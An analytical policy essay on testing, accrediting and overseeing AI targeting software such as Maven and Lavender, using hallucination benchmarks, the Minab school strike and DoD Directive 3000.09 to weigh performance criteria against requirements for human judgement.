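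Once the software is in regular use, the force has to watch for drift, a decline in performance over time. Detecting it takes a lot of checking. Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations a day and specialists thoroughly re-examine 50 of them. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the specialists will find on average one error a day instead of one every two days, and they will need about three weeks to be fairly sure that the change is more than chance. By then the software will have made some 20,000 nominations, about 400 of them wrong. A sudden jump in the number of nominations, or in the share with high confidence scores, would show up within a day, but it might reflect a change in the enemy's behaviour rather than a fault in the software.

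Someone also has to decide in advance which findings would require withdrawing the software from service, who gives the order, and what happens to the target nominations already in the database. Withdrawing it is realistic only if staff have kept practising without it. The Federation of American Scientists says there is no agreed interval for retesting a system in service, and wants the Pentagon to study the question.

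### Where the inference breaks

The rule of three applies only to cases like those the testers sampled, and war changes those cases. Fuel shortages empty the roads of cars, troops travel in buses, and families load their furniture onto lorries and drive at night. Even after 3,000 trials without a failure on peacetime pictures, the detector's failure rate on such scenes could be 0.1% or 20%. Testers can stage some wartime conditions on a range, but only those they anticipate.

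The average failure rate is a poor guide to reliability when an enemy can look for failures and exploit them. Suppose a detector misses launchers under one in every 1,000 possible camouflage patterns. A test on 300 randomly chosen patterns has about a 74% chance of finding no failures. If the enemy discovers the pattern that works and paints it on every launcher, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 100%.

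Feedback from strikes often can't correct the estimate, because nobody learns what a destroyed building contained. Suppose a force strikes 100 buildings and its assessors find out what 40 were used for, and two of those were civilian. The share of wrong targets could be from 2% to 62%, depending on the other 60. The 40 are unlikely to be typical, because assessors learn most about places where journalists have been or where stored ammunition blew up. There is even less evidence about nominations that analysts rejected and launchers that the software never flagged.

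Suppliers update their large language models every few months, and a new version may be more accurate on average yet fail on cases that the old one handled. The White House memorandum offers some protection because it directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so officials can order a retest when they learn of a change.

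Sometimes officials replace the model themselves. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on the Pentagon's fast-tracked migration from Claude to other suppliers' models. The Pentagon has little time to test the replacements because its January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release.

General-purpose models also need far more testing because each can be used for many tasks. A launcher detector only detects launchers, but a language model may translate an intercept, summarise a file, draft a briefing and rank targets within an hour. Testing 50 such tasks under ten sets of conditions, with 300 trials for each combination, takes 150,000 trials. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon has authorised eight suppliers of frontier AI for its most highly classified networks, and testing one model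 from each would take 1.2 million trials. Some unfit uses would also pass by chance. A model with a 1% failure rate on all 50 tasks would, on average, complete 300 trials without a failure on two or three of them.

In The Cipher Brief, a former NGA official proposes that general models only coordinate the work, while narrow tools, each tested and accredited for its function, carry it out. This would considerably reduce the number of trials, but testers would still have to check whether the general model picks the right tool and reports its result faithfully.

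### The harness, the test range and accreditation

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common way to run such tests. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT. Its core is an evaluation harness, software that connects to a supplier's model, gives it tasks, then scores and reports the results. The harness must work on unclassified and classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

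The government also wants its own benchmarks to run on the harness. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the benchmarks must break the capabilities a mission needs into measurable tasks, resist gaming by suppliers and use open models to set fair baselines.

The harness would cover several steps of the procedure by simulating failing networks, running automated attacks and letting experts compare the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck, in Military Times, quotes the announcement's question of whether human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The combination in the example of the 1,000 buildings would fail this demanding standard, because the analysts with the software beat the analysts alone but lost to the software alone.

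A shared harness would also let the government compare suppliers on equal terms. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon now relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. Proposals were due on 24 March, but no contract award appears to have become public, so MYSTIC DEPOT does not yet show that officials can measure what they want to measure.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national security AI. It gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit them. The president's science and technology assistant and the National Cyber Director review the methods before publication "where appropriate". Finished methods may therefore stay secret, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the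 methods were being withheld or the deadline had been missed.

The commitment to an AI test range is weaker. The range is one item in a roadmap for computing resources that was due within 90 days, and it depends on funding from Congress. Officials could meet the deadline with a document that only proposes a range.

War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs funding for the work. It does name the officials who must write the test methods, but applying a method to every new model is a much bigger job than writing it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office might do that job, roughly in half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

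The NGA's accreditation of computer-vision models is further along. When the NGA (2024) launched its pilot, it said that accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a programme's model development and test procedures. On this description, an assessor would check how the makers of the launcher detector collected their pictures and counted its errors. That gives a buyer more reason to believe the supplier's figures. Accreditation can also remain valid after the model is retrained, because the procedures may stay the same while the errors change. But sound procedures do not guarantee a low error rate in a particular province, and the former NGA official writing in The Cipher Brief proposed a statistical score against the conditions of each mission.

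By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day validation process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that firms with accredited models could gain an advantage in bidding for contracts, because buyers would consider their systems vetted for operational use. Buyers may then be tempted to rely on an accreditation for uses that nobody examined.

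The effort was still under way in July, when *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) linked it to a request for new analytic tools whose details are classified. No list of accredited models appears to be public.

### Measured error rates

Public error rates for image recognition in targeting are out of date. The most recent ones War on the Rocks could cite are 2024 results in which Maven did worse than human analysts, and the article notes that nobody outside the programme can say whether that gap has since closed, widened or reversed.

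Most published error rates for language models come from civilian tasks. According to War on the Rocks, frontier models hallucinate, or make things up, on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries. The range comes from *HalluLens*, but most of the 13 models behind it were not frontier models. They date from around 2024, and ten are open models, several of them small. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B had the highest, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 45%.

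The models also had to answer questions about Wikipedia articles from memory. Analysts would often give a model the documents instead, and the danger then is that its summary contradicts them. Bang and colleagues treat this as a separate type of hallucination, which the 27 to 85% range does not measure.

Three benchmarks cover newer models. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares a model's answers with a reference world whose facts the testers control. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counts how often models name nonexistent software packages, using nearly 40,000 responses per model.

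| Benchmark | Models | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluLens*, short questions | 13 older models | 27–85% of the questions they answered |
| *HalluHard* | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8%, or 38.2% apparently with web search |
| *HalluHard* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0%, or 30.2% apparently with web search |
| *HalluWorld*, hardest cases | GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 17.1% |
| *HalluWorld*, hardest cases | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 17.8% |
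| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | five newer models | 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named |

Much of the spread in hallucination rates comes from the task. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2's rate was about 32% on code and 75% on research questions. With what appears to be web search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 84% to about 30% on research questions but rose slightly on code, from 26% to 29%. The *HalluWorld* figures overstate the models' average rates, since they come from twelve settings picked because at least five models had hallucinated there at least 20% of the time. Newer models are not better at everything. On package names, the best of the five newer models did about as well as the best model of 2024.

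Refusals can reverse a ranking of models. GPT-5.4-mini declined 31.5% of the prompts in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Of the five models, it had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned but the lowest share of responses containing one, because a refusal counts as a response without an invented name. The 27% for Llama 3.1 405B also doesn't show how often the model refused. It declined 57% of the *HalluLens* questions and answered only 32% of the full set correctly, against 53% for GPT-4o.

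Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* covers the newest models and includes AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong guesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, so even the best model did not answer about a third of the questions correctly. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, presumably because it rarely attempts an answer.

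None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can reconcile two intercepts or notice that a building has changed hands, and there appears to be no public benchmark for that kind of intelligence work. An intelligence staff could make one from old questions whose answers it has since learned. Three hundred such questions would measure an error rate of around 20% to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether the model should draft summaries for analysts to check.

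## The argument that performance criteria are enough

Suppose testers can reliably show that a system nominates the wrong building at most once in 100 times in a stated use. A government could then buy the system with the best figures and ignore the supplier's politics, moral limits and views on human control.

In The Cipher Brief, the former chief AI officer of the NGA comes close to recommending performance criteria alone. The officer calls for "fit-for-purpose" evaluation, which judges a model by its intended mission, and sees the lack of a framework for it as the greatest risk. The officer also calls the supposed conflict between safety and performance "a false dichotomy". Dario Amodei's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons is about performance too. He objects that today's models are not reliable enough, so a later one might qualify. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long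 argued that machines could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not act out of fear or anger.

The former NGA officer does not go all the way. The officer wants systems to meet the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, including its demand for human judgement, treats the law of armed conflict as absolute, and would never give a model control of nuclear missiles, however smart it became. Somebody who cared about performance alone would first ask how often the model launched by mistake. The pure version is still worth setting out, because the milder ones borrow their force from it:

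1. What matters about a targeting system is the outcome, which is good if the force correctly identifies lawful targets and spares civilians.
2. A system's performance in proper tests predicts that outcome.
3. People make mistakes too, so the fair test is whether the system does better than the human process it would replace.
4. A standard that does not track the outcome adds nothing, or does harm by keeping out a better system.
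5. Therefore a government should choose targeting systems by performance criteria alone.

The argument is most persuasive when standards conflict. Suppose 2% of detector A's nominations are wrong, compared with 5% of detector B's, but a rule unrelated to detection excludes A. Using B instead leads to 30 more wrong nominations per 1,000. Anyone who favours a further standard has to explain why it justifies the additional errors.

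### What counts as a good outcome

Most people agree that outcomes matter, but testing cannot determine which targets are lawful. Testers need an answer key, and somebody else has to write it. If the key counts every employee of an enemy ministry as a lawful target, a system that scores 99% will reliably label the ministry's clerks as lawful targets.

A defender of performance criteria can reply that this is true of any tool. Lawyers and commanders first decide what the force may attack, and a buyer then asks which system best finds those targets. That division of labour is fair, but it means performance criteria would be enough only to choose among systems for a use already approved on other grounds. People who think some uses are wrong however accurate the system is would contest that approval.

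The law judges conduct as well as results. A commander who does everything feasible to verify a target may have broken no rule even if the strike hits a school. Skipping the checks breaks the rule on precautions, even if the strike happens to hit a barracks. Supporters of performance criteria can reply that careful checking reduces the number of wrong strikes over thousands of attacks, so a force that cares about outcomes will want it anyway. This seems right for a long campaign, but it gives a commander little reason to check when a single strike is urgent and the target is probably genuine.

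Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, objects instead to how these systems are used. He told O'Connor that militaries use them mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, a system could identify every target correctly and still contribute little to the war's aims. A bad strategy is not a fault in the detector, but a ministry that buys software for the number of targets it produces has already assumed that more targets help win the war.

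### Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the hardest recent case for the claim that tests predict outcomes. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account. It relies largely on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the two-storey building and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

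The missiles appear to have hit what their crews aimed at. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, saw "very precise targeting" in pictures of the site, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). The strike hit nearly every building in the military compound, as well as a clinic that had been walled off from the base in 2022 or 2023. Lewis suggested within days that planners had not updated their target list. The hit on the clinic supports his explanation because the clinic, like the school, had once been inside the base.

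The officials told Bloomberg much the same. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old military classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The mistake was visible in commercial satellite images, including one from 2018 that shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

It is less clear what the targeting staff looked at. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that they had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That fits poorly with the other evidence, because a picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse, or nobody may have looked at it closely.

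Accounts also differ on whether anyone received a warning. The officials Bloomberg cited blamed over-reliance on Maven, which some staff had trusted to flag stale records. But SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the attack on the school.

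Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have been in the underlying databases but not on Maven users' screens, which would be a fault in how engineers had connected the systems. Or the commanders may have seen the warnings and gone ahead, in which case the software had no more information to show them. The published reports don't establish which happened at Minab.

Time was short in either case. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught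 the error.

A United Nations fact-finding mission was harsher than the officials. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission found that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, and that their failure to update the record and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the finding also covered a second strike the same day, in Lamerd. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied images and videos, but it is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction needs. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report, and the White House dismissed the UN body behind it.

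The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Cooper has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack. It is still unknown how Maven ranked the site, whether the language model Claude handled the record at any point, and who saw which warnings.

A model that did the software's existing tasks more accurately probably would not have changed the outcome. As far as anyone has reported, nobody had asked an image detector to look for a playground, and a better language model would only have summarised the outdated record more faithfully. Software with a different task might well have helped. Palantir added re-checking tools after the strike, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies.

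Someone who thinks performance criteria are enough can take this as support. On this view, the mistake was to test a component when the outcome depended on the whole process, and the remedy is to test the whole process. Testers could plant 100 outdated records in a copy of the target database, give the staff and their software a deadline like the one in February, and count how many of those records reach the approved list. Such a performance test might have exposed the weakness before the war.

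The reply saves the claim that tests predict outcomes, but the test result would then depend on the age of the records, the links between databases, the number of staff and the commanders' patience, and a supplier controls few of those. A ministry could no longer choose a model by its score, because the same model would pass at one headquarters and fail at another. The ministry would also learn little from the planted records about whether a commander would override a correct warning, unless the exercise reproduced the pressure to do so.

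### Lavender

At Minab the data were wrong, whereas critics of Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks individuals, object to the task the military gave the software and how it used the output. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how the military had used Lavender's list of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

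The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this, calling some of the claims baseless. They said that they use no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one, and that the software in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in IDF directives. The account that follows rests on claims by anonymous officers, which the military partly denies and outsiders cannot check.

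According to these officers, the military approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of its list and finding it 90% accurate. If the figure came from that check, it measures precision, the share of marked men who belonged on the list. The check would have been an ordinary test of a classifier, but it could not measure how well the system would perform after the people it scored had fled, changed phones and moved in with relatives.

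The checkers also needed a definition of who belonged to Hamas. Sources said the military had not bombed the homes of junior Hamas members in earlier wars, but now treated suspected members of any rank as potential targets. One source told +972 that the people who trained Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers in the training data. Checkers using the same loose definition would have counted Lavender as correct when it marked such a worker as an operative.

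The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the military permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. They described attacking the men at home with unguided bombs, after a review that one officer estimated took 20 seconds. The IDF says it strikes only military targets and respects proportionality.

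Suppose 100 strikes each target one man whom Lavender has marked as a junior operative, with a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike. At 90% precision, ten of the men are not operatives, and the limit allows up to 1,500 other deaths. Perfect identification would eliminate those ten errors, but the limit would still allow 1,500 deaths. That figure is a ceiling, not an estimate of how many people died. It shows that the number of civilian deaths permitted could matter far more than the error rate.

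So a more accurate model would have spared some of the men wrongly on the list, but not the families of the men correctly on it. Better tracking would have prevented strikes on houses the target had already left, which +972's sources also described, but it would have made it easier to strike a man while he was at home with his children.

A defender of performance criteria might answer that harm to bystanders is also part of the outcome, and that testers should measure it, for example by comparing the predicted number of people in a house with the actual number. Accurate predictions are useful, but no test can determine whether a limit of 15 bystanders is acceptable. The software would meet its specification equally well if the limit were zero.

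### Compared with people

People have made terrible targeting errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor writes that AI played no part and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. In August 2021 the US military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. It would be odd to reject an AI system for making errors 2% of the time if the staff who would otherwise do the work make them 6% of the time.

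The human rate is hard to establish. Armed forces rarely publish it, and a fair comparison would need people and software to judge the same cases with the same time and information. The published numbers for Maven fall well short of this standard. The Brennan Center cites reports from 2024 that Maven's success rate with tanks fell from about 60% in good weather to 30% in snow. The analysts' 84% has no separate figure for snow, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether bad weather widens or closes the gap.

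Minab is hard to use as evidence against software for the same reason. People had created the outdated record, and a staff working entirely by hand could have fired the same missiles at the same site. A slower process would have given somebody more time to notice the football pitch, but people had already failed to correct the record for about nine years.

Even a good comparison of average error rates can miss differences in how errors cluster. Analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a model makes the same ones. Feldstein warns that, when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, design flaws can easily "lead to outsized problems". A model might make no errors in nine campaigns of 1,000 targets each, then get 300 targets wrong in a tenth because the enemy's ambulances resemble its command vehicles. Its average error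 rate would be 3%, half the 6% of a human staff that makes 60 errors in every campaign, but a government might still reasonably prefer the staff.

Defenders can answer that people share mistakes too. Analysts learn from the same manuals, read the same database and believe the same false report, as the long persistence of the Minab record suggests. Testers can measure how strongly errors cluster among analysts and in AI systems, so they can still compare the two if they account for this clustering.

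### More targets, more mistakes

Comparing error rates also leaves out the number of targets, which software can greatly increase. Suppose a staff working by hand nominates 50 targets a day and gets 6% wrong, while with new software it nominates 1,000 a day and gets 2% wrong. If the force attacks them all, wrong attacks rise from 3 a day to 20, even though the error rate has fallen.

| | By hand | With software |
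|---|---|---|
| Nominations a day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 6% | 2% |
| Wrong nominations a day | 3 | 20 |
| Days needed for 5,000 targets | 100 | 5 |
| Wrong nominations among 5,000 | 300 | 100 |

The software's error rate would be a third of the staff's, but it would make twenty times as many nominations. It would produce fewer wrong nominations a day than the staff only if it made fewer than 150 in total, and at full output it would need an error rate of 0.3% to match the staff's three. Its 2% error rate may not hold at full output, because people would have far less time to check each nomination. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses before Congress raised a related concern, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

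The last two rows of the table contain the best reply. If the enemy has 5,000 targets and the force means to attack all of them, the relevant number is the total for the war, which the software reduces from 300 wrong attacks to 100. If the force has enough aircraft for only 50 attacks a day with or without the software, the software reduces wrong attacks from three a day to one. Faster nomination does harm only if it leads the force to attack more targets than it otherwise would.

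A second reply is that speed shortens the war. With 20 wrong attacks a day instead of three, the war would have to be about 6.7 times shorter for the total number of wrong attacks to stay the same. That is a large reduction, but a smaller one is enough if other causes of civilian deaths are counted too. If hunger, disease and the enemy's fire together do as much harm each day as ten wrong attacks, the comparison is 30 against 13, and the war would have to be about 2.3 times shorter.

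The two wars in which armed forces have reportedly used such software most heavily offer some evidence on these replies. By July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". That suggests the stock of targets was limited, as the first reply assumes, although the 4,000 targets that Caine said emerged in real time show that it was not fixed at the outset. There is no sign that faster targeting shortened the war. In late November O'Connor wrote that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer, but there is no such campaign to compare this one with.

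The first reply seems weaker in the case of Gaza. The Israeli air force ran out of targets there in 2014 and again in 2021, and in 2019 the military set up a directorate to find more. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the IDF until 2023, said that the directorate's software generated 100 targets a day once it was activated in May 2021, up from about 50 a year. His figure may describe a peak, because according to another account the system produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. By mid-December 2023, the military said that it had struck more than 22,000 targets, at over twice the daily rate of 2021. Nobody outside the military knows how many of these came from software. Still, its willingness to bomb the homes of junior militants suggests that the supply of targets grew partly because it accepted less important ones.

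Better records could show whether the software makes a campaign more violent or more careful. Investigators would need monthly counts of nominations, attacks and confirmed wrong attacks, and the same counts for a comparable period before the software was introduced. If attacks rise along with nominations, a shortage of targets had been limiting them, and the software has added to the violence. If attacks stay level and the share of wrong ones falls, the software has made the campaign more careful. Investigators should also check whether commanders accepted lower-ranking targets, less certainty or more civilians at risk as the lists grew. The software's effect on the length of a war is much harder to establish and may remain a matter of judgement.

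### Rules that make the figures believable

A standard with no bearing on the outcome adds nothing, almost by definition. For example, a requirement that a model give politically neutral answers is irrelevant to a program that only detects launchers, and would do harm if it led the ministry to buy detector B. But the argument also depends on the claim that no standard except performance has any bearing on the outcome. This is doubtful, because a buyer who sees only a performance figure has to trust whoever produced it.

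Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 1.5%, and its supplier wants to claim a rate under 1%, which 300 trials without a failure would support. A single test of 300 trials has about a 1% chance of producing that result. If the supplier runs 20 such tests on different data and publishes only the best, the chance rises to about 19%. Every published number would be accurate, but the buyer would still be misled. A rule that suppliers must disclose every test they ran makes the published figure much stronger evidence, even though it does not improve the software. The same is true of a rule that someone without a stake in the sale must run the tests.

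The Brennan Center wants Congress to go further by requiring testing before and during use, and by making the Pentagon report the known risks and failures of the systems it acquires. It cites a battlefield communications system by Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. The Army called that system a "black box" in 2025 because it could not tell whether unauthorised users had access to data and applications, though it has apparently reduced the problem since. A government that cannot inspect a system in this way has to rely on the supplier's claims about part of its performance.

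Governments can also withhold evidence. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the Minab strike the deadliest reported strike of the war and notes that the full story was still unknown four months later. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the findings' release in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. Its findings would show far better than any benchmark how a targeting process that includes AI performs under pressure, but testers elsewhere cannot learn from them while they remain secret.

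Keeping test results secret has a purpose, since an enemy who knows which camouflage defeats a detector will use it. But the relevant committees of Congress and testers with security clearances could still see the full results, while the public learns only that the tests took place and who ran them.

A defender of performance criteria can accept all of this, and the former NGA officer already does in asking for evaluation that is "rigorous, transparent, and statistically sound". Independent testing and disclosure then count as part of measuring performance. That is a reasonable use of the term, but any other rule that can be shown to reduce wrong attacks could then count as a performance criterion too, even if it doesn't concern software.

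The Pentagon could test whether to require review by specialists in civilian harm. It could give a team of them the target list from the first day of the Iran war, including the known errors without identifying them, and count how many errors the team stops and how long the review takes. If the team caught none, the case for requiring the review would be weak. If it caught the school on that list, a government that cared only about outcomes would have to require the review, even if every model in the process had passed its tests.

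## Human judgement as a requirement of its own

American policy requires human judgement over the use of force in addition to good test results. Campaigners in many countries want a stricter international rule. A ministry could instead test human review like any other safeguard and keep it only if it stops enough wrong attacks. Anyone who requires human judgement has to decide what the person must be able to do, and whether to keep the person even if the software gets better results alone.

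### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

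DoD Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to perform well as well as leave room for human judgement, and a weapon that fails either requirement fails the directive. The official summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, lists demonstrated "performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". Under the full text, testers must try the weapon against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off the attack or consult the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off.

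Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision are exempt, because a person often could not approve each shot in time. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

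Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. It sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack with no operator in the loop, but in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites it for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

Decision-support systems appear to fall outside the directive, because it does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It mentions software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks selected ones only as a function of a weapon, and Maven is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. In the strike on the school in Minab, for example, people had selected the building and the missiles flew to it, so the directive's rules on target selection offered no protection.

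Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the next version of the directive should cover AI that advises on or automates steps before and after a weapon fires. It also raises a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a specific group that a person selected, but a whole model of tank does not count as such a group. The directive does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still the group that the commander approved.

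The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so a new version was due in September. Senator Ruben Gallego and other Democrats feared that the administration would use the update to reduce human input. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by late November, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. Officials may have missed the deadline or withheld the new version.

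### Appropriate judgement and meaningful control

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level changes with a weapon's operating environment. It may also depend on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it could fail.

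Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It has no agreed definition either, but most versions require a person to know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to foresee what an attack will do, and to be able to prevent or stop it. Merely putting someone "in the loop" does not achieve this. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that the person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow to intervene or may trust the machine too readily.

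The two standards give the same result for many weapons. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defences in open sea, watches them and can stop them exercises both judgement and control. The standards give different results for a weapon that searches a wide area for enemy radars for several hours after losing contact with its operator. Senior officials could decide that a commander who had studied the area and the weapon's limits exercised appropriate judgement in launching it. Most supporters of meaningful control would object that nobody knows which radar the weapon will attack or what will be next to that radar, and that nobody can call the weapon back.

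Judgement can take place early and cover many later attacks, while control has to last until the attack or close to it. The directive contains elements of control, such as limits on time and area and the ability to deactivate functions. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, and for some weapons it may mean no human decision about the individual target.

A buyer also can't always tell from the machine how much a person will decide. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator must still make the final call on an attack. If only a force's own procedures require that final call, the force can drop the requirement without changing the drone.

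### Catching errors and answering for a killing

People who want a human decision before an attack give two different reasons. One is that people catch the machine's mistakes. Wood and Rebera imagine security software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees that the man has no weapon and does nothing. This reason is about performance, so it supports keeping the guard only as long as he improves the results. By the same reasoning, a second program should replace him if it caught more false alarms than he did.

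The other reason to require human judgement is that somebody must answer for a killing, and software cannot stand trial, feel remorse or explain itself to a victim's family. On this view, it would be wrong to hand the decision to kill to a system even if it never misidentified anyone.

Wood and Rebera add that a system may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a reason to spare it. An enemy conscript washing in a river is a lawful target, but an officer may see no need to kill him. They argue that this kind of judgement cannot be reduced to rules, because if it could, engineers could build it into the software. They seem to overlook that software can learn from examples without written rules, as it did to recognise faces and translate jokes. Responsibility is a firmer basis for requiring human judgement, because it does not depend on limits to what machines can learn.

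The two reasons conflict when people make a system's results worse. In the earlier example, the software misjudges 80 of 1,000 buildings on its own and 100 when analysts can override it. Someone who values people only for catching errors should remove the analysts, or let them intervene only where they help. Someone who thinks a person must answer for each killing will keep the analysts and accept 20 more misjudged buildings, some of which may be homes.

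According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew shot it down. Under extreme stress, the crew rejected this output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Plenty of people could be held accountable for the decision afterwards, but that did not save anyone on the airliner.

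A defender of human responsibility can reply that the officers who chose to use a system, and set its limits, can answer for its attacks without approving each one. This avoids harmful overrides, but it weakens their responsibility. A commander who authorises software to select thousands of targets cannot explain why a particular house was among them, and nobody else can either if the software is opaque.

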